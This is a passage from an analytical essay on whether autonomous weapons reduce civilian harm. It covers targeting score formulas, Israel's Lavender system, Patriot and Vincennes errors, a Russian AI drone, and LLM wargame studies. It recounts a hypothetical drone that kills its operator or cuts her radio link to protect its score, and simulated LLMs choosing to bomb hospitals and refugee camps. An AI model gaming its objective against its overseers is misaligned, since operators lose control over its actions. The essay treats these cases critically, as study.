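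Suppose the target is an enemy command post in a town. The weapon can strike now, while the street outside is busy, or wait for night, when the street will be nearly empty but the officers may have left. With invented figures and V set at 10, the options score as follows.

| Option | p | E | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 5 | −51 |
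| Wait for night | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weapon strikes now at a weight of 0.5, waits at 1 and holds fire at 15. It switches from striking to waiting at a weight of about 0.86, where 9 − 4w = 6 − 0.5w, and from waiting to holding fire at 12, where 6 = 0.5w. Its sensors and aim are equally good in all three cases. Better sensors would improve the estimates of p and E, but would not help determine what the weight should be.

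A weight is easier to judge as a rate of exchange. V/w is the number of harmed civilians that would exactly offset certain success against the target. At a weight of 0.5 the command post is worth 20 civilians, at 1 it is worth ten, and at 15 it is worth less than one. Only this ratio affects the weapon's choice, so if a government fixed w by law, its commanders could get round the law by raising V. If they raise V from 10 to 20, the weapon strikes at a weight of 1, just as it did at 0.5.

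The formula with a required chance of success contains no weight, but someone must still choose the minimum chance, p_min. If p_min is 0.5 the weapon waits for night, and if it is 0.8 the weapon strikes now. The formula is also dangerous because the weapon never holds fire as long as some attack meets the requirement. If striking now would harm 400 civilians, a weapon with p_min at 0.8 would still strike, and its owners could truthfully report that no other option meeting the requirement was less harmful. A designer could prevent this with an upper limit on E, but someone would have to choose that limit too.

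### Who counts, and for how much

Now suppose the software doesn't count half of the civilians in the street, perhaps because it treats men of a certain age as fighters. The recorded E falls from 4 to 2 for striking now and from 0.5 to 0.25 for waiting. At a weight of 1, striking now scores 7 and waiting scores 5.75, so the weapon strikes now. The strike will still harm four civilians on average, but the log will show an expected two, and the army can still report that the weapon minimised civilian risk at the approved weight.

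Halving the count has the same effect on the decision as halving the weight. But anyone who reads the formula can see a change in the weight, while a change in who counts may be hidden in the thousands of labelled examples from which the software learned to recognise fighters. If the software mistakes a shopkeeper for a fighter, it removes him from E and may also count his death towards V.

A single figure for civilian harm also doesn't show which side the civilians are on. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley points out that autonomous weapons may have to make trade-offs between friendly and enemy combatants, friendly and enemy civilians, and combatants who have surrendered. Suppose that destroying a rocket launcher would harm three civilians who live beside it, and sparing it would harm one civilian in the attacker's own town. If we ignore the launcher's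 military value, a weapon that weighs all civilians equally would hold fire, but it would attack if it gave its own side's civilians four times the weight.

Risk to the army's own soldiers can change the weapon's choice in the same way. Waiting for night might mean leaving a team near the command post to watch it, with an expected loss of 0.2 soldiers. If u is the weight on a soldier's life, waiting scores 5.5 − 0.2u and striking now scores 5, so the weapon strikes now if u is more than 2.5. A designer might consider it a modest preference to value one of his own soldiers as much as three civilians. Here, though, that preference would expose an extra 3.5 civilians to harm, on average, to save an expected 0.2 soldiers and improve the chance of success, a trade that Simpson and Müller would not allow.

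E also doesn't distinguish between intended harm and side effects. Each civilian death adds one to the total, whether a fragment killed her or the weapon was aimed at her, although the principle of distinction forbids aiming at civilians. The problem is worse if harming civilians is part of the plan. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel, software that lists buildings in Gaza for the Israeli military to attack. According to intelligence analysts quoted in the press, one category, "power targets", consists of civilian structures that the military attacks to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza. If V includes that pressure, civilian suffering raises the score.

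Eckersley concludes that systems making such decisions should not use a single strict objective function. He relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which prove that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy a short list of attractive principles, because together the principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. He thinks similar conflicts are likely between almost any competing goals. The theorems are about how many people should exist and how well their lives should go, which a weapon does not decide, so extending them to other goals is plausible but unproven.

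Eckersley's remedy is to let a system treat some options as incomparable, which is useful even if the theorems don't carry over. Suppose an army's advisers agree only that w should lie somewhere between 0.5 and 2. Both attacks on the command post beat holding fire throughout that range, but striking now is better at 0.5 and waiting is better at 2, so the advisers' agreement doesn't settle which attack to choose. Eckersley suggests that the system could then search for a better option, ask a human, do nothing or choose at random, though he considers none of these ideal. Asking a human would also make an autonomous weapon depend on the radio link again.

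### Why a flat ban is hard to apply

A ban on killing civilians, which some people prefer to putting a weight on civilian lives, must still specify how much risk is allowed, because it is never certain whom a weapon will hit. A ban only on attacks that are certain to kill a civilian would allow an attack with a 90% chance of killing a child, while a ban on attacks with any risk of killing a civilian would prevent the weapon from ever firing.

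In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) favours absolute constraints for AI systems in general and proposes a way to deal with uncertainty. The system calculates each option's expected violation of its duties and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n. It then chooses the option with the smallest rounded violation, using ordinary expected value only to break ties. This rule allows a person to drive to the supermarket, because the tiny risk of killing someone on the way rounds to zero.

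Suppose all the harm in the command-post example consists of deaths, and the weight for breaking ties is 1. If n is 2, striking now stays at 4, while waiting and holding fire both round to 0. The ordinary score breaks the tie, and the weapon waits. If n is 0.5, waiting stays at 0.5 and the weapon holds fire. If n is 10, all three options round to 0 and the ban has no effect. Barrington says that n depends on the context, so somebody has to choose it, and that choice is about as hard as choosing a weight.

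Rounding small risks down to zero can also give a system a reason not to check before it shoots. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill Amber but save many other people. If it isn't, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he checked the chamber, he would not fire, whatever he found. If he doesn't check, and his 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, the lives he might save are a reason to fire. Barrington argues that systems with absolute constraints need not behave irrationally, but a weapon that did better by its own standards when it didn't check would be poorly suited to a law that requires attackers to check.

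A more practical problem is that small risks add up. With n at 2, the risk from each night attack like the one on the command post rounds to zero, yet a hundred of them would be expected to kill 50 civilians. Barrington notices this and suggests rounding more finely as a system takes more risks. A weapon would then have to keep a running total, and someone would have to decide whether it covers a day or the whole war, and one drone or the entire air force. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fierce commentary on the Israeli campaign, complains that the law treats each attack separately, so an army can defend each strike whatever the total harm.

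Adding up expected harm avoids that problem, but it treats a 1% chance of killing 100 people in a hospital as no worse than the certainty of killing one person. A commander might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. To reflect this, the formula would need a penalty for very large losses, and someone would have to choose its size.

Narrower bans are easier to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott wants AI to prevent attacks on protected symbols and sites and on people who signal surrender, much as Arkin's governor was meant to. A red cross on a roof is easier to recognise than a civilian, and if the software detects one by mistake, the army only misses a chance to attack. Someone still has to decide how clear the cross must be before the software blocks an attack, and an enemy may paint one on an arms depot. Such a ban would prevent some terrible mistakes, but most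 civilians don't carry a protected symbol.

### When the measurement departs from the aim

A weapon acts on measurements that stand in for p and E, not on their true values, and a score based on those measurements can improve while the real result gets worse. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) apply this familiar worry about AI to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*. They say the challenge is ensuring that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects, and they discuss why an intelligent system can pursue a dumb goal.

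Hartridge and Walker-Munro begin with a hypothetical from a military AI conference. In the story, as told in an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War with both researchers, a drone kills its own operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". A drone could do this without malice if it earned points for destroying targets and none for obeying, because an operator who called off attacks would lower its score. An engineer could subtract points for killing the operator, but the drone might then cut her radio link. Hartridge and Walker-Munro likewise warn that apparently simple solutions may not work, and they consider what this means for testing such weapons and for states' duty to ensure respect for the law. Testers would probably notice a fault this crude, however.

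Engineers might not notice that ordinary estimation errors can make a weapon tend to underestimate the harm of the attack it chooses. Suppose the software compares 20 ways of attacking a building, each of which would harm three civilians on average, and its estimates are wrong by up to two either way. It picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will probably be close to one. The estimates were correct on average, but the estimate for the chosen plan is about two too low. The more plans the software compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose harm it has badly underestimated. Engineers can reduce this error by checking the chosen plan against independent data, if they have any and there is time.

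### Lavender

Officers reportedly set several of these numbers in the Israeli military's Lavender software. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and humans decide whom to attack. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak describe a scale from 1 to 100 and a threshold that officers could adjust. A lower threshold gives the army more targets and, in general, more mistakes.

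*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the software's existence. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The army often attacked these people at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

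The officers knew that about 10% of the marks were errors. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from checks on a random sample, and that the army then approved extensive use of the software. If the rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But such a check only measures how often the software's marks match the checkers' idea of a militant. According to Fortune (2024), the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the checkers also thought of those workers as militants, they would not have counted marking one for attack as an error.

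Officers also had a limit on how many bystanders they could kill. Fortune reports a limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports up to 20 for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. A limit of 20 implies that killing one junior militant can be worth the lives of 20 civilians, the same ratio as in the command-post example when the weight is 0.5.

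This limit may matter much more than the error rate. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, ten of whom are really civilians, and each strike also kills the 20 bystanders the limit allows. The strikes would kill 2,010 civilians. If the software made no mistakes and the army cancelled the ten wrong strikes, 1,800 would die. If the software stayed the same but the limit fell to two, 210 would die. These figures are the most deaths the rules would allow, not estimates of actual deaths. But when the limit is high, even perfect identification can do little to protect civilians. A limit also differs from a weight, because a limit of 20 allows an attack expected to kill 19 people as readily as one expected to kill nobody.

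The estimate of how many people are in a building also matters, and Fortune reports that the army got this wrong in some cases. Human Rights Watch describes a separate tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked mobile phones to see which blocks civilians had left. Phone masts give only a rough location, and many people could not charge their phones after Israel cut the power. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could therefore wrongly conclude that an area was empty. The army's estimate of deaths would then be within its limit, but the attack would kill more people than the limit allowed.

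### What the military denies and what is now known

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike rather than approving strikes by category, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

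Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military does deny using AI to identify militants, but this is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, its signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool starts from people whom the army already suspects and looks for others who resemble them. A book by the unit's commander suggests that belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones might count as a resemblance, though civilians in a war also do these things. Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population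 for suspicion conflicts with the legal presumption that people are civilians.

Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Abraham's sources said "Where's Daddy?" did, alerting operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. But the evidence for the error rate, the 20-second checks and the limits on civilian deaths still comes mainly from anonymous officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but that the evidence suggests the tools served speed more than accuracy.

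There is better evidence about the war as a whole. In 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by that May. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted 53,000 dead. On these figures, at least 83% of the dead would have been civilians. The true share could be lower, because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name, or higher, because the ministry probably missed many deaths. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but called them incorrect three weeks later. The total covers every kind of attack, so it doesn't show how many people died because of Lavender.

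The same investigation describes a failed attempt to measure success. The commander of Unit 8200 sent his staff a daily count of militants killed, which some of them called the "war dashboard". Itzhak Brik, a retired general, says that officers lied about the numbers because the army treated more deaths as more success. One battalion killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, though an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed. Even an honest count would have been a poor measure of whether Hamas was weakening, since American intelligence estimated that the group had recruited 15,000 people during the war. Engineers who trained a weapon on the battalion's records would be teaching it to count dead civilians as military gains.

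### Whether an explicit weight is better than a hidden one

Some officers defended Lavender. According to Common Dreams, one told Abraham that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and that checking junior suspects was not worth the effort. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, likewise presents the software as inevitable in that war. A soldier quoted in a column that Formosa Deportiva reprinted gave a better reason. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a comrade who had lost a friend two days before. This is Arkin's argument, made by someone who had used such a system. He may have been right about his comrade, but a machine permitted 20 civilian deaths per target could easily kill more civilians than an angry soldier permitted two.

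Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept this and reply that the limit is at least a number. Soldiers also weigh civilians' lives against their own and against the mission, but nobody can look up the weights they use, which may change when they are tired or upset. Engineers can test a machine in thousands of simulated attacks to see how it makes these trade-offs. A parliament can debate the result, and an army can correct every machine at once. Governments already publish numbers of this kind in other fields. Eckersley mentions the "value of a statistical life" that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses in its cost-benefit analyses, and the quality-adjusted life year used by the British health service.

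This is a good reply, and the dispute over Gaza partly supports it. Critics could argue about a figure because officers had reported one, and the column in Formosa Deportiva claims that virtually no legal expert thinks 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant is lawful. A pilot's private judgement would be much harder to debate in this way.

But the public learned the figure because officers talked to journalists, not because the army disclosed it. Armies have good reason to keep such limits secret, since an enemy who knew the limit was 20 could keep 21 civilians near every commander. Confidential inspection by an outside body might allow the limits to be checked without revealing them to the enemy. The comparison with health and environmental agencies is also imperfect, because the people whose lives those agencies put a value on can usually vote against the government, unlike the residents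 of an enemy town.

Inspectors would also need to see much more than the weight. Human Rights Watch points out that machine-learning systems don't show how they reach their results, so inspectors might be able to read w without anyone being able to explain how the software estimated E. A useful test would be to rerun past attacks, counting everyone as a civilian unless there was good evidence otherwise. If the weapon that had struck the command post at once waited for night in the rerun, inspectors would know that the immediate attack had depended on who was left out of the count.

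## How soldiers and machines have performed so far

Arkin's low opinion of soldiers rests partly on MHAT IV, a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006. A mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and published the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). For the first time, the team asked about ethics as well as health. It asked the troops what they thought of civilians, how they and their units had treated civilians, and whether they would report a comrade.

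The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that about 10% of the troops surveyed admitted abusing noncombatants or damaging their property. Abuse meant hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. About a third had insulted or cursed civilians, according to the Sun Journal, and HuffPost reported that more than 40% supported torture in some cases. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed the answers in the first two rows below. The third row comes from an official subcommittee on military justice, quoted in Time.

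| Share who agreed | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

These are bad figures, but they can't be compared with a machine's record. The ethics questions about troops' conduct covered insults, damage to property, hitting or kicking, and the rules of engagement. Killing came up only in a separate list of combat experiences. The team also counted people who admitted to something at least once, whereas a weapon test would measure the share of attacks that were wrongful. Some questions were about the unit, so several members of a platoon could have described the same incident.

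It is also hard to say whether the true figures were higher or lower. According to HuffPost, officials told reporters that they had chosen the units with the most combat exposure, so misconduct was probably less common in the force as a whole. But soldiers have obvious reasons not to admit to kicking a civilian. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops with hostile thoughts about noncombatants had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had.

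The link between stress and misconduct is the result that best supports Arkin. The Los Angeles Times reported that troops who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to have hit or kicked a noncombatant. The army found a similar link when it surveyed troops again in 2007, even after adjusting for the extra time that such soldiers spent outside their bases. About 19% of junior soldiers with depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with about 10% of other junior soldiers.

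If a fifth of soldiers have such a problem and it causes the whole difference, the overall rate is about 11.7%, and curing everyone would reduce it to 9.9%, or by roughly a sixth. About two thirds of the soldiers who damaged property would have had no such problem. A machine would also lack these soldiers' ordinary fear and anger, so it might prevent much more than a sixth of the damage. But we can't tell from the survey what soldiers did out of fear and what they did because of bad leadership, or because they thought Iraqis deserved it.

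### Mistakes made in good faith

The survey was mostly about things that soldiers knew they shouldn't do. But Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, found that many of them happened because troops mistook civilians for fighters. This could favour machines if they turn out to recognise people better than soldiers do. But a machine that is merely calmer than a soldier will make the same mistake if it has the same poor view of a man digging beside a road.

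In a 2013 study, Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He thought one reason was that drone crews had less training in how to avoid such casualties. On Arkin's reasoning, drone pilots should have killed fewer civilians, because they are in no danger and can often watch a compound for hours before deciding whether to strike. The data were classified, so outsiders can't check whether the drones had harder missions. The study suggests that taking the attacker out of danger is not enough to protect civilians, but it does not show how an autonomous weapon would behave, because humans chose all the targets.

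The USS Vincennes incident, which Arkin cites as an example of people under stress ignoring contrary information, is a better case for the machine. On 3 July 1988 the warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. But the airliner was climbing, and the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, had recorded the climb correctly. The US Navy's investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had misread the data.

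A machine acting on the recorded altitude would not have classified the aircraft as diving. It might still have fired, because the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Whether it fired would have depended on rules that people had written in advance about when such facts indicate an attack. The large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays during a battle. A simpler remedy would have been to show the altitude on the large screens, with an arrow to indicate that it was rising. This might have saved 290 people without giving a machine any control over the missiles.

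### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can launch its own missiles automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its software misidentified friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

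British investigators found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had very little time, thought a missile was heading towards them, and fired. In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told a battery to ready its launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

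These cases are awkward for both sides. The machine had no fear or anger and still got it wrong. But trained people were at the controls, and in the first case they acted on the machine's mistake. The dead were airmen rather than civilians, though software that can mistake a fighter for a missile could presumably mistake an airliner for one too.

How bad this record looks depends on whether one divides the mistakes by the number of engagements or by the number of chances to make one. Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A Pentagon review instead emphasised that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units. The units therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and even a very rare fault was likely to kill somebody.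 Both calculations are right. The first shows how far to trust the system when it fires, and the second is closer to the risk a pilot faces on each flight. Anyone who compares a machine with soldiers has to use the same denominator for both, since one mistake per thousand people seen can be a very different record from one mistake per thousand shots.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published an investigation that August, and several journalists reported the case that month, including Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the investigation, reports that human operators launched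 the drone towards a petrol station and that software on board then chose what to hit. The drone's makers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear the building on its way down and exploded near people sheltering below.

The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly good. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the aircraft had no antennas for remote control, and that its small computer held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The code is stronger evidence than the missing antennas, which prove little on their own because a drone can also follow a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. But most of these findings come from Ukrainian officers and specialists, who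 have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that her assessment depended on the findings being confirmed. Ukraine's former defence minister told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode, as early as 2024.

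Two things went wrong at Zaporizhzhia. The drone flew into a wall, which a pilot with a working camera might have avoided. People had also picked a petrol station in a city as the target and trained the software to look for its propane tanks, which the drone would have blown up if it had flown perfectly. This second problem was a human decision rather than a software error, and better recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tanks.

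Nobody has suggested that the drone had anything like Arkin's ethical governor, so the attack is not a fair test of the weapon he has in mind, but it is evidence of what armies will build when they are in a hurry. The drone's computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia, which makes it, says it sells the device to students and start-ups. If cheap drones like this one become common, comparing soldiers with a carefully designed machine will be irrelevant to most of the civilians concerned.

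No one can work out an error rate from a single attack. Outsiders don't know how many such drones Russia has sent or what the others hit, although air-defence officials said this one flew in a group of about six. Even a full record would soon go out of date. According to Tom's Hardware, people in Zaporizhzhia have since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If this works, the drones will overlook some propane tanks and may attack other things that look more like them.

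### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can at least count every decision in a simulation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) counted the decisions of three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1). He wanted to explore what might happen if armies used such models in decision-support systems that propose plans to a commander, so the models chose among described options and did not have to find targets with a camera.

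In each simulation, the same model ran all six invented countries in a 14-turn crisis. On each turn, a country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were against military targets such as airbases, five against "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

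He also gave every dual-use and civilian target a harm score, based on the average number of civilians killed in three real attacks on that kind of target in the past ten years. A bridge scores 5, a railway station 30, a refugee camp 86, a hospital 210 and a residential city 221. Military targets have no score. All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations.

| Model | Civilian targets hit per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use targets hit per simulation |
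|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about a sixth | 14.77 |

The models struck civilian targets far less often than they would have by choosing at random. If every country used all its actions, each simulation contained 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices, and random choices would have produced 42 such strikes, or about 17%. Gemini-2.5 chose such a strike about 0.4% of the time and LLaMA-3.1 about 1.4%. These rates are still alarming, because the options were plainly labelled and bombing a refugee camp is never lawful. The difference between the two models is statistically significant, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The rate of these strikes varied little by region.

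The strikes were also clustered. Gemini-2.5's rate works out to 27 civilian strikes in its 30 simulations, but all of them occurred in about five simulations, an average of more than five each. The average harm score of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, perhaps because the countries were retaliating against each other. A tester who examined only the first few turns would have thought the models safer than they were.

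But that average score can mislead. A country that bombs one hospital has an average of 210. If it then bombs nine bridges, the average falls to 25.5, although the expected number of dead rises from 210 to 255. The number of civilian strikes is easier to interpret. So is the worst single strike in each simulation, which Drinkall also reports. It was highest for LLaMA-3.1.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged the models to be aggressive, and he presents the scores only to compare the models with one another. An engineer could have prevented every civilian strike in the simulation by deleting five options from the list, but in a real war the hard part is telling which targets are civilian, as it is for Arkin's governor. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

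The most important gap for the lower-harm argument is that no humans played the game. Drinkall notes this and proposes comparing human and machine decisions in future work. People would not necessarily have done better. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery, a scholar of wargames, that people become more willing to escalate, even to nuclear weapons, when a computerised game is very abstract and hides the harm to people. A group of officers with the same list of 30 options might also have bombed the port and the power station.

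Mavi and colleagues have given language models unlawful targeting orders to see whether they refuse, which comes closer to testing whether a machine could stand in for a soldier who disobeys. Drinkall objects that a model's refusal of a flagrantly illegal order reveals little about how it would handle the many doubtful cases, such as a railway station used by both troops and commuters.

### What a fair comparison needs

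Soldiers and machines have mostly had different jobs. Patriot systems defend against missiles, while soldiers on patrol search houses and guard checkpoints. If armies give machines the easy missions, as Arkin recommends, the machines' record will overstate how well they perform compared with soldiers.

| | Wrongful attacks by soldiers | Wrongful attacks by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | 18 in 4,500 (0.4%) |
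| Towns | 120 in 4,000 (3%) | 25 in 500 (5%) |
| Total | 122 in 5,000 (2.4%) | 43 in 5,000 (0.9%) |

The machines seem almost three times as accurate as the soldiers overall, but they are worse in both open country and towns. Their total is better only because they spend most of their time where there are few civilians to hit. A government that read only the bottom row and sent the machines into towns would get more civilians killed. The totals could also make the machines look worse than they are, if an army used them mainly for missions it considered too dangerous for people.

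A fair comparison also requires the soldier and the machine to have the same sensors and rules. If a machine with a thermal camera does better than a soldier with binoculars, the camera may explain the difference. If the machine has orders to wait until someone shoots at it and the soldier may fire as soon as he feels threatened, the test is partly comparing two sets of orders. Arkin could fairly reply that his argument rests on this difference. But an army can also order a drone pilot to wait, so that test should compare the machine with a person operating a similar robot from a safe distance.

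A fair comparison has to count mistakes in the same way for soldiers and machines. The subcommittee that Time quotes found evidence that troops and their leaders had been reluctant to report incidents to their command, perhaps because they feared for their careers or were loyal to their comrades. If soldiers wrongly attack someone in 1% of engagements but report only half of these cases, their official rate is 0.5%, and a machine that makes half as many mistakes, all of them recorded, will look no better. Machines have the advantage that they can log every shot, but the log will show how the software classified the target, which may be wrong, so investigators still have to find out who was hit.

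### The soldier with the machine's help

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he gave permission to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

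Ramos had been fighting all night, but he doesn't blame fear or anger. He trusted his men, and all his information supported the same conclusion. He thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had been combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still believes it would be a mistake to let a machine make the decision, and wants machines to inform a commander without replacing her.

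Ramos argues that fighting on the ground depends on judgement, which he thinks AI can't supply. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier works out which from the context and the child's behaviour. A computer compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify, but he argues that more data and faster computers will not make up for the lack of judgement on a city street.

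He may be right about streets, especially as enemies will keep inventing new ways to fool the software. But in his own story human judgement fails under good conditions, and one case isn't enough to conclude that machines would always do worse. If a machine recognised the child correctly more often than soldiers did, it would be odd to prefer the soldiers because they understood what a child was. He is perhaps also too optimistic about the sky, where the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot software both made their mistakes.

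He more usefully suggests comparing the machine with a soldier aided by the same technology, a standard that defenders of autonomous weapons seldom use. Suppose that a soldier mistakes 4% of civilians for fighters and a machine mistakes 2%. On a simple reading of the lower-harm argument, the machine should replace the soldier. But the army could let the soldier fire only when both of them identify a fighter. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong about 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08% of civilians, which is 1/25 of the machine's error rate alone.

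That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the soldier's and the machine's errors are independent, when both may mistake a shovel for a rifle at dusk. The soldier may also come to trust the machine and approve whatever it proposes, as some Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, which would bring the rate back up to 2%. The battery that shot down the Tornado had people in this position. Requiring agreement also lets more real fighters go. If the soldier and the machine each fail to recognise 10% of them, together they will let 19% go, and some of those fighters may kill people, including civilians.

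Still, the rule can't lead to more civilians being shot than if the machine acted alone, unless the soldier's presence changes the machine's behaviour. If there is time to apply the rule and a soldier is on the spot or has a working link, removing him is justified only if the machine does better alone than with him. The case for full autonomy is therefore strongest where a person would be too slow to help, as with missiles approaching a ship. It is much weaker at the checkpoint, where the man in the coat takes half a minute to cross the road and a soldier has time to help decide.

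### How many attacks a test would need

Suppose an army did all this properly and wanted to know whether its machine was really better. Let p₁ be the share of the soldiers' engagements that are wrongful attacks and p₂ the machine's share. The number of engagements needed on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard of significance, which means that if there were no difference, the test would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With illustrative rates of 1% for soldiers and 0.5% for the machine, the formula becomes

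n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

So the army would need about 4,700 engagements by soldiers and another 4,700 by machines. It would expect about 47 wrongful attacks in the first group and 23 or 24 in the second. If the machines were only slightly better, with wrongful attacks in 0.9% of engagements, the army would need almost 150,000 engagements in each group.

The formula assumes that engagements are independent. But mistakes in war tend to come in groups, like the civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, because the same tired platoon or faulty software update causes several of them. If engagements come in batches of 20 with a modest correlation of 0.05 within each batch, the requirement roughly doubles, to about 9,100 engagements on each side. The army would also need this many for each type of mission it wanted to judge separately. Otherwise, it could use only the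 bottom row of the table.

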